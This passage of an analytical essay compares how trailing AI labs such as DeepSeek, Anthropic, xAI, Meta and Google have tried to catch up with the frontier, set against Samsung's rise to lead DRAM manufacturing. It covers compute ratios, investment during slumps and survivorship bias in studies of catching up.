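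Google was ahead when its researchers invented the Transformer, but OpenAI took the lead in language models and released ChatGPT in late 2022. Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of its search business. Google had caught up by the era of reasoning models, when it and OpenAI took turns in first place. But in July 2026, scaling01 found that Google's models were already behind Chinese ones on the Intelligence Index. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored two points lower than Moonshot's K3.1 Pro.

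A lack of chips can't easily explain that. Google DeepMind had nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and nine times as much as a lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute. But about half of Google's AI compute serves cloud customers, and much of the rest runs search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI notes that some observers think Google has lost confidence in DeepMind this year, which could affect how many chips the lab gets.

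OpenAI's original rise is in some ways a better precedent for a small lab than Anthropic's, because OpenAI passed a much larger company, Google. But it did this by scaling up a published design, not by copying Google's products. It bet more heavily on scale than Google did, and Microsoft paid for much of the compute. That looks more like starting afresh than catching up first.

These cases show that compute alone isn't enough to lead, but not that a lab can lead without it. Every lab that has held first place since the end of 2024 had at least about a third as much compute as the best-supplied lab.

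### Samsung in memory chips

Samsung is the best-known case of a firm that caught up from far behind and then led for decades. In 1983 it decided to make DRAM, the working memory of computers, which American and Japanese firms then dominated. Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron in the US and bought manufacturing technology from Sharp in Japan. By the end of the year it had a working chip, about four years after the first firms to make one.

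Each new generation of DRAM held four times as much data as the last, so chipmakers knew what to aim for next. Samsung set up one development team in South Korea and another in California, where it hired engineers who had worked at American chip companies. It was about two years behind the leaders with the 256-kilobit chip and about six months behind with the 4-megabit chip in 1988. In 1992 it was among the first to develop a 64-megabit chip, and it became the largest DRAM maker in the world. It kept that position until early 2025, when another Korean company, SK Hynix, passed it in sales.

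Samsung's heavy investment during slumps was central to this. A chip factory takes a year or two to build, so one started in a slump is ready for the recovery. The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM chip fell from about $4 in 1984 to around 30 cents in 1985, far below Samsung's production cost. Intel gave up DRAM that year. Samsung lost roughly $300 million by 1987 but kept building factories and developing new chips. When demand recovered and memory became scarce in 1988, it had the capacity to profit.

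Samsung did much the same in the early 1990s. While Japanese companies were cutting back after their country's financial crash, it invested in a factory for wafers 200 millimetres across instead of 150. Manufacturers cut chips from these silicon discs, and the larger size yields about 1.8 times as many because it has about 1.8 times the area. Most rivals considered the change too risky.

A follower can catch up with much slower growth when the leader's investment slumps. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's capacity and two years to match it. If the leader triples its capacity every year, the follower has to multiply its own by 3 × √10, or about 9.5, each year. If the leader stops investing, the follower needs only about 3.2-fold growth a year.

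AI has not yet had such a slump, so trailing labs have had no pause in which to catch up. A slump might not help the smaller Chinese labs, since they depend on investors who would probably be the first to withdraw. It would favour firms like Alibaba, Google and Meta, which have profits from other businesses, as Samsung did.

Samsung had other advantages that today's trailing AI labs lack. It belonged to one of South Korea's largest business groups, which could cover years of losses, and the government helped such groups borrow cheaply. Under a 1986 agreement with the United States, Japan, then the leader, accepted minimum prices for its chips, and the higher prices helped Samsung grow. In AI, by contrast, American policy restricts the followers.

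Keun Lee and Chaisung Lim (2001), in *Technological Regimes, Catching-up and Leapfrogging*, compare Samsung's case with other Korean industries and distinguish three ways of catching up:

- **Following the path.** The latecomer goes through the same stages as the leaders, only faster. Korean makers of consumer electronics, personal computers and machine tools did this.
- **Skipping stages.** The latecomer takes the same path but leaves out some steps. Samsung started with the 64-kilobit chip and never had to master the 1-, 4- and 16-kilobit generations.
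- **Creating a new path.** The latecomer turns to a technology that the leaders have not yet settled on. Korean firms did this with CDMA, a digital system for mobile phones, when most of Europe was using a different one.

Lee and Lim argue that firms put more effort into catching up when they can predict where a technology is going and can get the knowledge they need. Memory chips met both conditions, while AI meets them only partly. Labs can expect larger training runs to produce better models, and they can learn a lot from publications and rivals' outputs. But few people outside OpenAI knew before September 2024 that reasoning models would be the next step.

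Most trailing AI labs have followed the leaders' path or skipped stages of it. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first language models only in 2025, after the early scaling era had ended. Within a year, its models accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that passed through the OpenRouter marketplace, according to Gul. But price matters a great deal there, so this share doesn't show that Xiaomi leads in capability. No trailing lab has yet created a new path that the leaders then had to follow, as OpenAI did with reasoning and Anthropic did with coding agents.

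Samsung's history shows that a firm can overtake the leaders without creating a new path. Samsung stayed on the leaders' path and moved faster by spending heavily when they did not. This supports the staging argument, since Samsung could hardly have developed the 64-megabit chip first without experience from earlier generations. Like Anthropic, Samsung greatly reduced its disadvantage in resources before it led.

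### The cases side by side

Each AI ratio below is OpenAI's compute divided by the other lab's, so a ratio below 1 means the other lab had more. Except where noted, the ratios cover all the compute a lab could use.

| Case | Starting gap | Resource ratio | How it closed the gap | Did it then lead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 2024–26 | 7 months with V3, about 4 with R1 | About 10 to 1 in training compute for R1 | Copied reasoning and used compute efficiently | No. It was about 8 months behind in April 2026. |
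| Anthropic, 2023–26 | About a year | Perhaps 5 to 1 in 2023, then 1.8 and 1.5 | Specialised in coding, then bought more compute | Yes, on one company's index, at intervals from July to October 2026 |
| xAI, 2023–26 | Started from nothing | 1.9 to 1 in 2024, 2.7 in 2025 | Built data centres very fast | For about four weeks in 2025 |
| Meta, 2024–26 | 71 days | 1.5 to 1 in 2024, 1.7 in 2025 | Large training runs | No. It fell further behind. |
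| Google, 2022–26 | Behind OpenAI after ChatGPT | 0.9 to 1 in 2024, 1.1 in 2025 | Its own research and chips | At times in the reasoning era, but not in October 2026 |
| Samsung, 1983–92 | About 4 years | No comparable figure, but smaller than its main rivals | Licences, then heavy investment in slumps | Yes, for about 32 years |

No lab in the table overtook the frontier with a tenth of the leader's compute. Only DeepSeek had that little compute, so the table can't show how often such a lab would succeed.

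The choice of cases also makes overtaking look easier than it is, because people rarely study followers that failed. Suppose 40 firms try to overtake the leader and four succeed. If historians write about all four successes but only four of the failures, the success rate appears to be 50% instead of 10%.

The Taiwanese memory chip makers ProMOS and Powerchip also licensed designs from foreign firms and built expensive factories. But the slump that began in 2007 left both with huge debts, and they gave up making standard DRAM under their own names. Investing through a slump works only if the firm can survive until the market recovers.

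Some AI labs have also stopped competing at the frontier after nearly reaching it. In March 2024, the American start-up Inflection announced a model that, by its own account, nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection had a better compute ratio than DeepSeek later had with R1, and it faced no export controls, but it had not found enough paying customers.

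A similar bias affects judgements of the labs still trying. China has dozens of companies that build language models, and attention has shifted from DeepSeek to Z.ai and Moonshot as each in turn came closest to the frontier. scaling01 points out that the two fastest-improving Chinese labs may be the ones whose risky bets succeeded. If so, a forecast based on their recent progress would be too optimistic, even for those two.

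AI's short history can also make overtaking look less likely than it is. R1 came out less than two years ago, while Samsung took nine years to reach first place in memory chips. In 1986, three years after it started, Samsung was still behind and losing money on them, so a list of failed followers made that year might well have included it.
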